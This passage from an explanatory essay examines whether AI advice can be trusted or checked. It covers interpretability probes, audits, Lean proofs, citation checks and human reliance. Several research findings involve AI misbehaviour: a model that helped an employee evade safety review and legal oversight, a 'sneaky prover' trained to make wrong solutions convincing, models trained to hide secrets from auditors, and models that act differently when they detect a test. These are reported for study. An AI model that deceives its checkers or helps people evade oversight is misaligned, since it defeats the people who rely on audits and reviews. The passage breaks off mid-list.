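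But some readable models perform much worse than opaque ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, scoring each out of 1. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost, a popular opaque method, scored 0.974. The paper's own readable neural network scored 0.955, although it scored lower than XGBoost on six of the seven datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, found that additive models were among the most accurate for predicting numbers. A hospital with a table of patient data therefore has good reason to try an additive model before it accepts an opaque one.

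### Why free text is harder

An additive model takes its inputs from the columns of a table, but a chatbot's user writes sentences. A developer could give each word its own curve, but "I take warfarin", "I stopped taking warfarin" and "my husband takes warfarin" all contain the same drug name and call for different advice. Adding pairs of words would not solve this, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words has almost 50 million pairs, and a list of pairs would still ignore word order. An additive model also produces a single number, while a chatbot has to write a reply.

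As a compromise, a language model could extract the patient's age and medicines from the message and pass them to a readable model, so that anyone could inspect the final calculation. But the extraction would still be opaque, and the method would work only for questions that somebody had already built a readable model to answer.

### Probes, features and interventions

Nobody has a readable model that can do what a chatbot does, so researchers try to inspect existing neural networks. A network processes a message in stages called layers. Each layer calculates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, has 28 layers with 3,584 activations per token, so a message of 100 tokens produces about 10 million numbers.

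Probes can also look for properties other than correctness, such as urgency. An urgency probe is a weighted sum of the model's activations that separates messages doctors have marked as urgent from the rest. If the probe also works on new messages, the activations contain information about urgency, but the model may not use that information when it writes its answer.

A sparse autoencoder can find ideas that nobody thought to look for. It is a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps most features at or near zero for any given token, which tends to separate ideas that share the same neurons. People or another language model then name each feature from the text that activates it. A feature that responds to "warfarin", "heparin" and "apixaban"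 might be named "blood thinners". The name is a guess, and the rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly.

To find out whether a feature affects the answer, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the answer changes. They can set it to zero, increase it, or copy in activations from a different message. This counterfactual test changes the model's internal activity instead of the user's words.

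### Where the letter comes from

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used all three methods to study why the answer format affects triage. They gave 60 vignettes to Qwen3-8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Each vignette's clinical text was the same in both formats, but one format added an instruction after it to choose a letter.

The researchers picked out three features in each model that responded to medical text. These were active on the vignette in both formats, but inactive in all 60 cases at the decision token, the last point before the model produces its letter. Probes for emergencies also did worse at the decision token. Their scores fell from between 0.95 and 1.00 on the vignette to 0.87 for the smaller Gemma model, 0.84 for the larger one and 0.53 for Qwen, which is close to chance. The most active features at that point mostly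 responded to the multiple-choice instructions.

Qwen chose an acceptable letter for 75% of the vignettes, so information about the patient probably reached the answer by a route that the probe did not measure. Another tool, which describes activations in words, still detected medical content at the larger Gemma model's decision token, though only as a secondary subject. Fraile Navarro and colleagues caution that a probe can detect information that the model does not use. When they intervened on features linked to the format in the smaller Gemma model, at most two of the 60 answers changed.

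The researchers learned more about that model from a test that required no access to its activations. When they shuffled which letter stood for which level of urgency, its average accuracy rose from 55% to 70%, close to the 72% it reached with free answers. The original order of the options had apparently caused most of the problem.

### A gap of 53 points

Basu, Patel and colleagues (*Interpretability without actionability*, 2026) tried to use a model's internal information to correct its mistakes. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages and notes. Physicians had judged 144 of them to contain a hazard, such as a dangerous combination of drugs. The model's replies flagged 65 of the 144 (45.1%), while a probe of its internal information separated hazardous from harmless messages with a score of 0.982. Basu and colleagues describe the difference as a 53-point gap between what the model knows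 and what it does.

That figure is too high, partly because it comes from subtracting a percentage of hazards from a score that measures something else. The two can be compared on accuracy, where the probe judged about 96% of the messages correctly and the model about 70%. The program that scored the replies also missed some of the model's warnings, because it searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" but not others such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". An improved version counted 105 of the 144 hazards (72.9%) as flagged, which reduces the published gap to 25 points.

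The probe's task may also have been easy. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were in the 200 messages that a physician wrote for the study, and only 12 were in the 200 messages from real patient encounters. A probe that only distinguished the two sources would score 0.83. The probe also scored 0.96 at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing, so much of the signal may come directly from the wording of the messages. If so, the result is weak evidence that the model had detected the danger but left it out of its response.

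The researchers tried four kinds of intervention. One used a different model, Steerling-8B, whose developers tried to make it readable by routing its calculations through 33,732 named concepts. The others used Qwen. The table gives the best result for each, along with a comparison that used random concepts:

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard-related concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
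| Switching off random concepts in Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Setting 20 hazard-related features to higher levels | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting activations towards those of correct warnings, at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| The same kind of shift at layer 23, with greater strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing Steerling-8B's hazard-related concepts worked no better than changing random ones. Nearly all of its concepts were almost inactive, so its answers apparently depended on other parts of the model. A model can therefore have thousands of named concepts and still be opaque.

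The last method was the most successful, but it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. Some of its corrections may also have been only changes in phrasing, since the improved scoring program counted 39 missed hazards for Qwen instead of 79. The features that had no effect came from an autoencoder trained on just these 400 messages, and features from a better autoencoder might have more effect.

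Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe to flag suspicious cases for human review. This seems more promising than steering the model, because the probe would not have to change the advice. But it would need testing on many more real messages, since 12 hazards are too few to estimate how often it would miss one.

### Does an explanation help to predict the next answer?

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge explanations by how well they help someone predict a model's behaviour when the input changes, a measure called counterfactual simulatability. Earlier tests of this kind mostly used planted hints.

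To find more natural examples, the researchers built a system called CHIVE, which works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. **Screen.** A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** The second model edits the prompt in several ways, collects 30 new answers to each version and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
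4. **Verify.** A language model acting as a judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a computer program that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

"Random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down, so with inputs of 10 and 2 the function gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" are misleading because the function does not treat its first input as a maximum. When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, wrong answers fell from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30.

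CHIVE has also traced bad advice to instructions that a user would not normally see. One model helped an employee avoid safety review and legal oversight because of a line in its standing instructions to be "direct, honest, and bold". A full investigation costs about one or two dollars.

### Three tools that did not help

Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test three tools for reading activations. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour, with and without each tool. The tools were a sparse autoencoder; an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations; and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words.

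None of the tools helped. With Gemma as the target model, Claude scored 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. GPT-5.5 did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the natural-language autoencoder. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

The tools usually described both the detail in the edit and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Its descriptions could also mislead. In one task where the user had not named a Twitch channel, Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The tool's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Claude wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

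The same kinds of tools had worked well in earlier audits, in which researchers trained a model to hide something and asked an auditor to find it. If a model has a secret word, for example, the tool may show a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. Ordinary advice rarely produces such an obvious clue. When a friend's remark changes a triage recommendation, the remark is already in the message, so detecting it does not show whether it influenced the recommendation.

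Karvonen and colleagues let Claude read the activations but not edit the prompt or intervene on the activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The study therefore does not show that interventions are useless, or that tools for tracing a model's calculations would fail. Some of the effects may also be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows the highest achievable score.

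The researchers acknowledge that anyone who can query a model can make the edit without the tools. They see the tools as most valuable when no clean edit exists, such as when auditors want to know whether a model behaved well because it detected signs of a test. But Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on questions with checkable answers as a bad sign for questions without them.

The researchers also trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own answers. This worked fairly well, even for hint tests that the training did not include. But a different model trained on the same examples did just as well, so the results gave no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own answers.

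### What auditors gain from access

The case for giving auditors more than a chat window does not depend on these particular tools. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, wrote when outside auditors of leading commercial models could generally do little more than ask questions and read the answers. They distinguish four kinds of access:

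| Access | What auditors can use | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Tests of accuracy, consistency and the effects of edits |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Confidence scores and better-targeted searches for failures |
| White-box | Weights and activations, with freedom to retrain the model | Probes, interventions and searches for hidden abilities |
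| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation and the developer's own test results | Tracing faults to decisions made during development |

Auditors with white-box access can find failures that ordinary questions would almost never trigger, because they can use the model's weights to calculate which inputs are most likely to cause them. They can also retrain the model slightly to see whether harmful abilities that the developer suppressed come back.

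Casper and colleagues hope that internal access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which is hard to establish with a limited number of questions. For example, if no probe can predict from a model's activations whether a user is liberal or conservative, the model is less likely to pander to users' politics. This argument is reasonable, but Qwen's triage results suggest caution. A probe detected almost no sign of urgency at the decision token, yet the model answered most cases acceptably.

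Outside-the-box access may be more useful for judging advice. The asthma rule made sense only to people who knew how hospitals had treated the patients in the data, and inspecting the weights would not have revealed that. Developers worry that auditors might leak their models or trade secrets, so Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their analyses remotely without copying the weights, or work at the developer's offices, much as nuclear inspectors visit plants.

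*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it produces concrete evidence of how the system behaves. Black-box tests show what advice people will get, but only for the inputs somebody tries. Internal access can suggest which inputs to try next.

It is less clear how much seeing inside the model adds to a good guess. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour, and gave older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In each case, the models named the cause within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

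## Can the output be checked without understanding the system?

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Someone looking for the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 might divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, and would succeed on the 24th attempt, with 89. Someone given the answer, 89 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. The check is the same whether the answer came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or an opaque AI system.

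A check like this avoids the reference class problem because it tests the answer itself, not the system's success rate on similar questions. It also stays valid if the developer replaces the model.

### The origin of the seeds

In October 2026 Claude solved an old cryptography puzzle, and its answer was easy to check. A US standard from 2000 lists elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to sign messages securely. Each curve comes from a 20-byte number called a seed. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation. Some people suspected the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a secret weakness. According to the best-known story, an NSA employee had made the seeds by scrambling a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

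*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning this story. In less than 30 minutes, Claude worked out that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock.

The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had announced a reward for the answer three years earlier, and he could confirm it without knowing how Claude had found it. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), he describes writing a separate program that starts drand48 with a given time, cuts its output into 20-byte pieces and rejects any piece that does not produce a valid curve. With the time set to 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd piece is the published seed of P-256, one of the curves in the standard.

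This could hardly be a coincidence. Even if Claude had tried 10,000 pieces for every second of 1997 and 1998, the chance of matching a particular 20-byte number by luck would be less than 1 in 10³⁶.

The program produces about twice as many valid seeds as the standard contains, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing half. The program also cannot confirm that the curves are safe, so that has to be argued separately. Valsorda calculates that the NSA would have had only about a billion options (2³⁰), even with a free choice of the time and some choice among the valid seeds. The technique that worried some cryptographers relied on about 2⁷⁰ options, a trillion times as many. This argument is convincing, but readers have to follow the reasoning to accept it.

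### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can make reasoning checkable too. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. Lean, a widely used language for writing such proofs, comes with a program that checks them and rejects any invalid step, however persuasive it sounds.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced hundreds of results from an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems and reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company had a Lean version the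 day after the model found the proof, and published both.

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, notes that OpenAI has retracted three of the October papers because of a sign error, and that none of the three had Lean code. But as the blog explains, Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, so somebody still has to confirm that this is the statement in the paper.

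Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. The blog gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of this statement, but it accepts the statement itself. A more common problem is a correct proof of a different statement. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers resolves a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only one of the corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it did.

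How much remains to be checked depends on the statement. Leech and colleagues point out that the Lean statement of one of OpenAI's results, about the Riemann zeta function, is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, which leaves little room for error. The company Axiom has formalised a much larger theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages. According to Xena, its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI, and the strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works.

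Even so, reading 5,600 lines is much less work than checking tens of thousands of pages. With Lean, people only have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant, whereas advice rarely comes with a statement that precise.

### Taking a recommendation apart

Parts of a recommendation can still be checked separately. Suppose that, before she ever took warfarin, the woman with the sore back asked a chatbot whether she should start. She is 72 and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. The chatbot recommends warfarin. Its case has four parts, shown here with invented but plausible numbers:

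| Part | In this case | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the case | She is 72 and has atrial fibrillation | Her medical records |
| General claims | Of 100 untreated people like her, 3 have a stroke each year; warfarin prevents two-thirds of these strokes and causes 1 extra serious bleed | Clinical trials and guidelines |
| Inference | Warfarin would prevent 2 strokes a year per 100 people (3 × 2/3) | Redo the arithmetic |
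| Weighing | Preventing 2 strokes is worth 1 extra serious bleed | No standard test |

The facts are often the easiest part to check, and she may be able to check them better than any expert. The general claims take more work, and they raise the reference class problem again, since somebody has to decide who counts as "people like her".

A computer can check the arithmetic, but medical inference is less secure than a mathematical proof. A valid proof stays valid when true premises are added, whereas a single new fact, such as a recent brain bleed, can overturn a medical conclusion that followed sensibly from everything else. A checker would therefore have to confirm both that the conclusion follows from the stated facts and that no other fact overturns it.

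The last part is a value judgement, and two well-informed patients could reasonably make it differently.

### Do the sources support the claims?

Many chatbots attach links to their general claims, which makes the claims look easy to check. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues tested such links with an automated system, SourceCheckup. They put 800 medical questions to seven language models and asked for sources. SourceCheckup split the replies into separate statements and made about 58,000 comparisons between these and the cited pages. Doctors who judged a sample agreed with the system nearly nine times in ten.

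Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of replies were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even when GPT-4o searched the web, about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its replies contained at least one unsupported statement. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of replies with five statements would be fully supported (0.7⁵). More than half of GPT-4o's replies were fully supported, so the unsupported statements probably clustered in certain replies. A user who finds one bad citation therefore has good reason to check the others.

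A statement may be true even if the cited page doesn't support it, because a model can state a fact correctly and link to the wrong page. If the page itself is wrong, a statement it supports may be false.

The models in that study are old, but research on legal citations suggests that the problem persists in newer ones. Williams reviews this research in *From Process to Evidence* (2026). Varun Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. In 2026, Patty Liu and colleagues found that newer generations of models did not always invent less than older ones.

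Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the checking. They planted errors in the citations of legal briefs and asked AI systems to find them. The system that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but more than half of the citations it flagged were correct. The systems reliably detected cases that did not exist and names that did not match. They were much worse at detecting wrong page references and real cases that the brief misdescribed. A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a case exists, but has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument.

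A citation check also covers only one of the places where a sourced answer can go wrong. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, studied a chatbot that answers questions from a database of facts about food, chemicals and disease. They distinguish three points of failure:

- The answer may misstate the facts that the system retrieved.
- The system may have retrieved the wrong facts.
- The database may be wrong or incomplete.

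When a user asked why spinach is good for gout, the chatbot looked up gout but failed to recognise spinach as something to look up. An answer based on that search could match its sources perfectly and still be of little use.

### Training a model to be easy to check

Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a prover-verifier game, an idea that Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. They used school-level maths problems with known answers:

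1. **Train a verifier.** A small model learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. **Train a helpful prover.** A larger model earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. **Train a sneaky prover.** The larger model also learns a second role, in which it earns rewards for *incorrect* solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
4. **Repeat.** The verifier trains on the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it, and the provers then train against the improved verifier.

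The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds of training. People with limited time also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although they took no part in the training. By contrast, when Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to check, but it solved more problems than the helpful prover.

The game guarantees very little about any single answer. In theory, the best strategies for both sides produce a verifier that accepts correct solutions and rejects incorrect ones, but real training is not guaranteed to reach those strategies. Training also requires known answers, which much advice lacks, and assumes that whatever convinces a small model will help a person. The results for the sneaky prover cast doubt on that last assumption, because people became worse at spotting its mistakes as training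 continued.

Later work extended the approach to much harder problems. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. DeepSeek first trained a verifier to find faults in proofs, using scores from human experts. It then rewarded the prover for writing proofs that the verifier rated highly and for accurately assessing the faults in its own proofs. It also checked whether the faults the verifier reported were real. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very difficult competition for undergraduates. This shows that a learned verifier can work without Lean, but competition proofs have an agreed standard of correctness, unlike advice about moving to another city.

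### A proof with every answer

Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a stronger approach in 2024. A self-proving model gives an answer and then tries to prove to a fixed program, the verifier V, that this particular answer is correct. Unlike the verifier in Kirchner's game, V does not learn from examples. People design it so that, for every question x, every wrong answer y and every possible model:

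Pr(V accepts y as the answer to x) ≤ s

Here s is a very small number, sometimes zero. This property, called soundness, does not depend on how the model works or how its developers trained it.

Amit and colleagues demonstrated the idea with greatest common divisors. Asked for the largest number that divides both 84 and 60, the model should answer 12. As proof, it gives two whole numbers, such as −2 and 3, and V makes two checks:

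- 12 divides both 84 and 60.
- (−2 × 84) + (3 × 60) = 12.

Any number that divides both 84 and 60 also divides the left side of the second line, and therefore 12, so no common divisor can be larger than 12. If the model answered 6 instead, its answer would pass the first check but fail the second, whatever whole numbers were used, because any sum of multiples of 84 and 60 is a multiple of 12.

The researchers trained models in two ways. In one, a model imitated examples of successful proofs. In the other, it attempted proofs and learned from the ones that V accepted. Imitation alone produced an acceptable proof about 60% of the time, but this rose to about 96% when the examples included the intermediate steps of the calculation.

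The 96% is an average success rate, so it could fall if the questions changed. But users would see the failures, because the verifier V would reject the proofs. With conformal prediction, by contrast, coverage can fall without anyone noticing. A sound verifier is therefore more useful to a user with one question than a high average success rate.

The hard part is writing V, which needs an exact definition of a correct answer and a proof that it can check in a reasonable time. Developers could probably write a verifier for a dose calculation, or for a timetable that must satisfy a list of constraints. Nobody can write one that determines whether a 72-year-old should take warfarin, although a verifier could confirm the arithmetic in the third row of the table.

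### What the answer leaves out

The woman could confirm that every statement in the chatbot's case for warfarin is true, well sourced and correctly calculated, and still not learn that she had a better option if the reply never mentioned apixaban. This newer drug also prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation. In a large trial it caused fewer serious bleeds than warfarin, and it does not require regular blood tests.

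Williams distinguishes errors of omission, where the output leaves something out, from errors of commission, such as an invented case or a misquoted source. Nothing in the output shows what is missing, so Williams argues that a lawyer can find an omission only by redoing the work the tool was meant to do. One New York judge has noted that AI-generated filings commonly omit higher-court decisions that bind the court hearing the case.

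When a lawsuit requires a company to hand over its relevant documents, software can search millions of files for them, and lawyers can estimate how many it missed. If the software discards 100,000 files and lawyers find 5 relevant ones in a random sample of 1,000 of those, it has probably missed about 500. This works because the files form a fixed set and a person can judge each one. Omissions from a piece of advice can't be estimated this way, because there is no complete list of the considerations that might bear on it to sample from.

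Omissions also matter when deciding what to check. Williams argues that lawyers need to know how often a tool makes each kind of error, how serious it is and how likely a reviewer is to catch it. Suppose that 10% of a tool's drafts cite an invented case and reviewers catch 95% of these, while 3% miss a binding decision and reviewers catch only 20%. After review, 0.5% of drafts would still cite an invented case and 2.4% would still miss a binding decision, even though invented cases were more than three times as common at first. Williams finds that nobody has collected this evidence for legal AI, although New York's guidance tells lawyers to understand their tools' limitations.

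Lee and colleagues saw the same limit when six people with experience in food science used VArify. Some noticed gaps in the database by drawing on what they already knew. Users could not check for a fact that was missing from both the retrieved material and their own knowledge. Six people are too few to estimate how often this happens.

One remedy is a checklist, written by specialists, of what any recommendation about preventing strokes in atrial fibrillation must address, such as kidney function, earlier bleeding, other medicines and the alternatives to warfarin. A person or another program can fairly easily check whether a reply covers each item, and one list serves every patient who faces the decision. Vardi and Sedoc's reliance certificate could suggest further items by revealing which details reverse the advice. But a checklist covers only what somebody foresaw. It might not include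 that this patient spends half the year on a boat, far from any clinic that could do her blood tests.

A second opinion can catch things that are not on any list. Suppose two advisers each overlook apixaban in 20% of cases. If their oversights are independent, both will miss it in 4% of cases. If the second misses it in half of the cases where the first does, which seems more realistic for two models trained on similar text, both will miss it in 10%, still half the risk with one adviser. A different company's model is likely to be more useful than a second run of the same one, and its prompt should not include the first answer.

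The second adviser only has to mention apixaban for the woman to know to ask a pharmacist about it. This can help even if the second adviser is no more reliable than the first and is wrong about what to do. Williams is right that reviewing a reply cannot reveal what is missing from it, but a second adviser might, without anyone redoing all the work. Thinking of the missing consideration is the hard part, and checking it afterwards may take a few minutes.

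The weighing is harder to check, but the chatbot can state what it assumed. Based on the numbers in the table, warfarin prevents two strokes for each extra serious bleed, so it is better than no treatment for anyone who thinks a stroke is more than half as bad as a serious bleed. The woman can check this threshold and compare it with her own view, so she does not have to accept the chatbot's values. This works when there are two main outcomes with known rates, but someone deciding whether to take a job in another city may have a dozen considerations and no numbers for any of them.

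### The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks

The ability to check answers also affects what AI systems become good at. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. This is easiest when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, as with a Lean proof or code that must pass tests.

Recent tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fit this pattern. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR found continued exponential progress on some tasks but weaker results on those that require judgement. METR's researchers found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

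Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that models can be worse at hard-to-verify tasks and still be improving at them. He thinks models are only a couple of years behind on these tasks, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to them. He also thinks verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer. He concedes that a few abilities, including conceptual reasoning, may be improving more slowly than average.

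METR's results are compatible with this, since models can be weaker at open-ended tasks and still be improving at them. The gap matters to someone taking advice because checkable mistakes are likely to become rarer first. A growing share of the remaining mistakes would then be omissions and poor judgements, which are the hardest for a user to detect. If Todd is right, those will become rarer too, but the woman still couldn't verify how the system weighed her own case, and would have to rely on its record with patients like her.

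## Do people check the advice, and do regulators make that possible?

A citation or a worked calculation makes advice safer only if somebody uses it to check the advice. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestions, leads people to follow wrong advice, while people who distrust a system reject correct advice.

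Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, measured both mistakes. People with no medical job read a language model's answers to hard medical questions, half of which were wrong, and then chose between two possible answers themselves. One group saw the model's answers with no sign of how uncertain they were. It followed 82.0% of the right answers and 47.2% of the wrong ones. For 100 answers of each kind, that gives:

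| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | 82 | 47 |
| Person rejects it | 18 | 53 |

These people reached the right answer in 135 of 200 cases (82 + 53), or about 68%. They did better than the model, whose answers the researchers had selected so that only 50% were right.

People might not improve on a more accurate chatbot. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time, and people follow its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. They would be right about 81% of the time (0.95 × 82% + 0.05 × 53%), less often than if they accepted every answer. At these rates, people improve on a chatbot only if it is right less than about 75% of the time. In practice, they would probably trust a better chatbot more, but they would then catch fewer of its mistakes unless they also became better at recognising them.

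A person can also rely on a system sensibly and still get bad advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore separates outcome-graded reliance, judged by whether the particular advice was right, from strategy-graded reliance, judged by whether following it was a sensible policy. Following a chatbot that is right about painkillers 97% of the time is a good strategy, even when a particular answer is wrong. To do better than 97%, the person needs some way to check individual answers.

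### People with AI and AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

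The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text or makes images, covering 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI outperformed people without it by a Hedges' g of 0.53, so the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people working alone. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone, compared with 0.23 below in the 2024 study.

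Both results can be true because people who sometimes overrule a better adviser usually perform at a level between their own and the adviser's. We can infer little from the averages about any particular use, because the results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. Fewer than 9% of the comparisons included the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

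Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement, but such a division is plausible for medical advice. A patient can tell a chatbot which medicines she takes, and it may be able to explain how they interact.

### Explanations that people can check

In the 2026 analysis, people also gained more from AI that gave explanations. This doesn't show that the explanations helped anyone spot mistakes, because if the AI is better than the person, anything that makes the person trust it more will raise their score, even an explanation they barely read.

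Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves on both the person and the AI only if it lets the person verify the answer. They give the example of a maze, where the AI has to say whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. If it answers "yes" and highlights a path, a person can trace the path in seconds. Without the path, the person has to solve the maze or take the answer on trust. (A highlighted path that runs through a wall proves less, because another path may exist.)

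Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer. For example, an explanation might show which words in a review most influenced the AI's verdict that the review was fake. In 21 of these 24, people working with AI did no better than the better of the person or the AI alone. In the other three they did better, but they also did so without the explanations. In the remaining five results, the explanation allowed verification, and people working with AI did better than either alone. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, so new experiments would be a fairer test.

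In one of the 21, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Participants who could see how the model calculated its prices were *less* able than the others to notice and correct its large mistakes, such as overpricing an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers suspected information overload. These participants were judging one price after another, whereas the doctors who would have caught the asthma rule had time to study a model before anyone used it.

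On this account, it matters little whether a stated reason accurately describes how the model produced its advice. If a chatbot advises against ibuprofen and quotes the warning on the warfarin label, the woman can check the label. If it instead reports that "warfarin" was the most influential word in her message, she learns something about the chatbot but cannot tell whether the advice is right.

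### What checking costs

Even a possible check may not be worth making. Let d be the time someone needs to decide without advice, r the time to read the advice, c the time to check it, and w the share of advice that fails the check, after which the person has to decide alone. Advice saves time only if:

r + c + (w × d) < d

Suppose a pharmacist needs 10 minutes to review a patient's medicines unaided and 1 minute to read an AI system's recommendation, which is wrong 10% of the time. If the pharmacist checks every recommendation and does the full review when one is wrong, those reviews add an average of 1 minute per patient. If a check takes 4 minutes, the average total is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 minutes, and the pharmacist saves 4. If it takes 8 minutes, the total is 10 and the advice saves no time. If it takes 10 minutes, as long as the unaided review, the total is 12 and the advice adds 2 minutes,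 though it might still be useful as a second opinion.

People who skip checks are therefore not always careless, and they have more reason to skip them as systems improve. If each check takes 4 minutes and 10% of recommendations are wrong, the pharmacist finds one mistake for every 40 minutes of checking. If 1% are wrong, finding one takes 400 minutes. That may still be worthwhile if the mistake could cause a serious bleed, but few people will keep checking all day when nearly every check confirms the advice.

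The woman with the sore back, by contrast, can't work out the answer on her own. Her best check may be to phone a pharmacist, which takes about as long as asking the pharmacist in the first place.

### Marking the uncertain parts

Designers could save people time by showing them where to look. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 American graduates, each of whom answered eight questions. The researchers prepared the model's answers in advance with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, so that everyone saw the same text. Participants could open links in the answer or use a search panel beside it. Each of the four groups saw a different display:

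- The answer with no indication of uncertainty.
- One uncertainty score for the whole answer.
- A diagram of the claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each.
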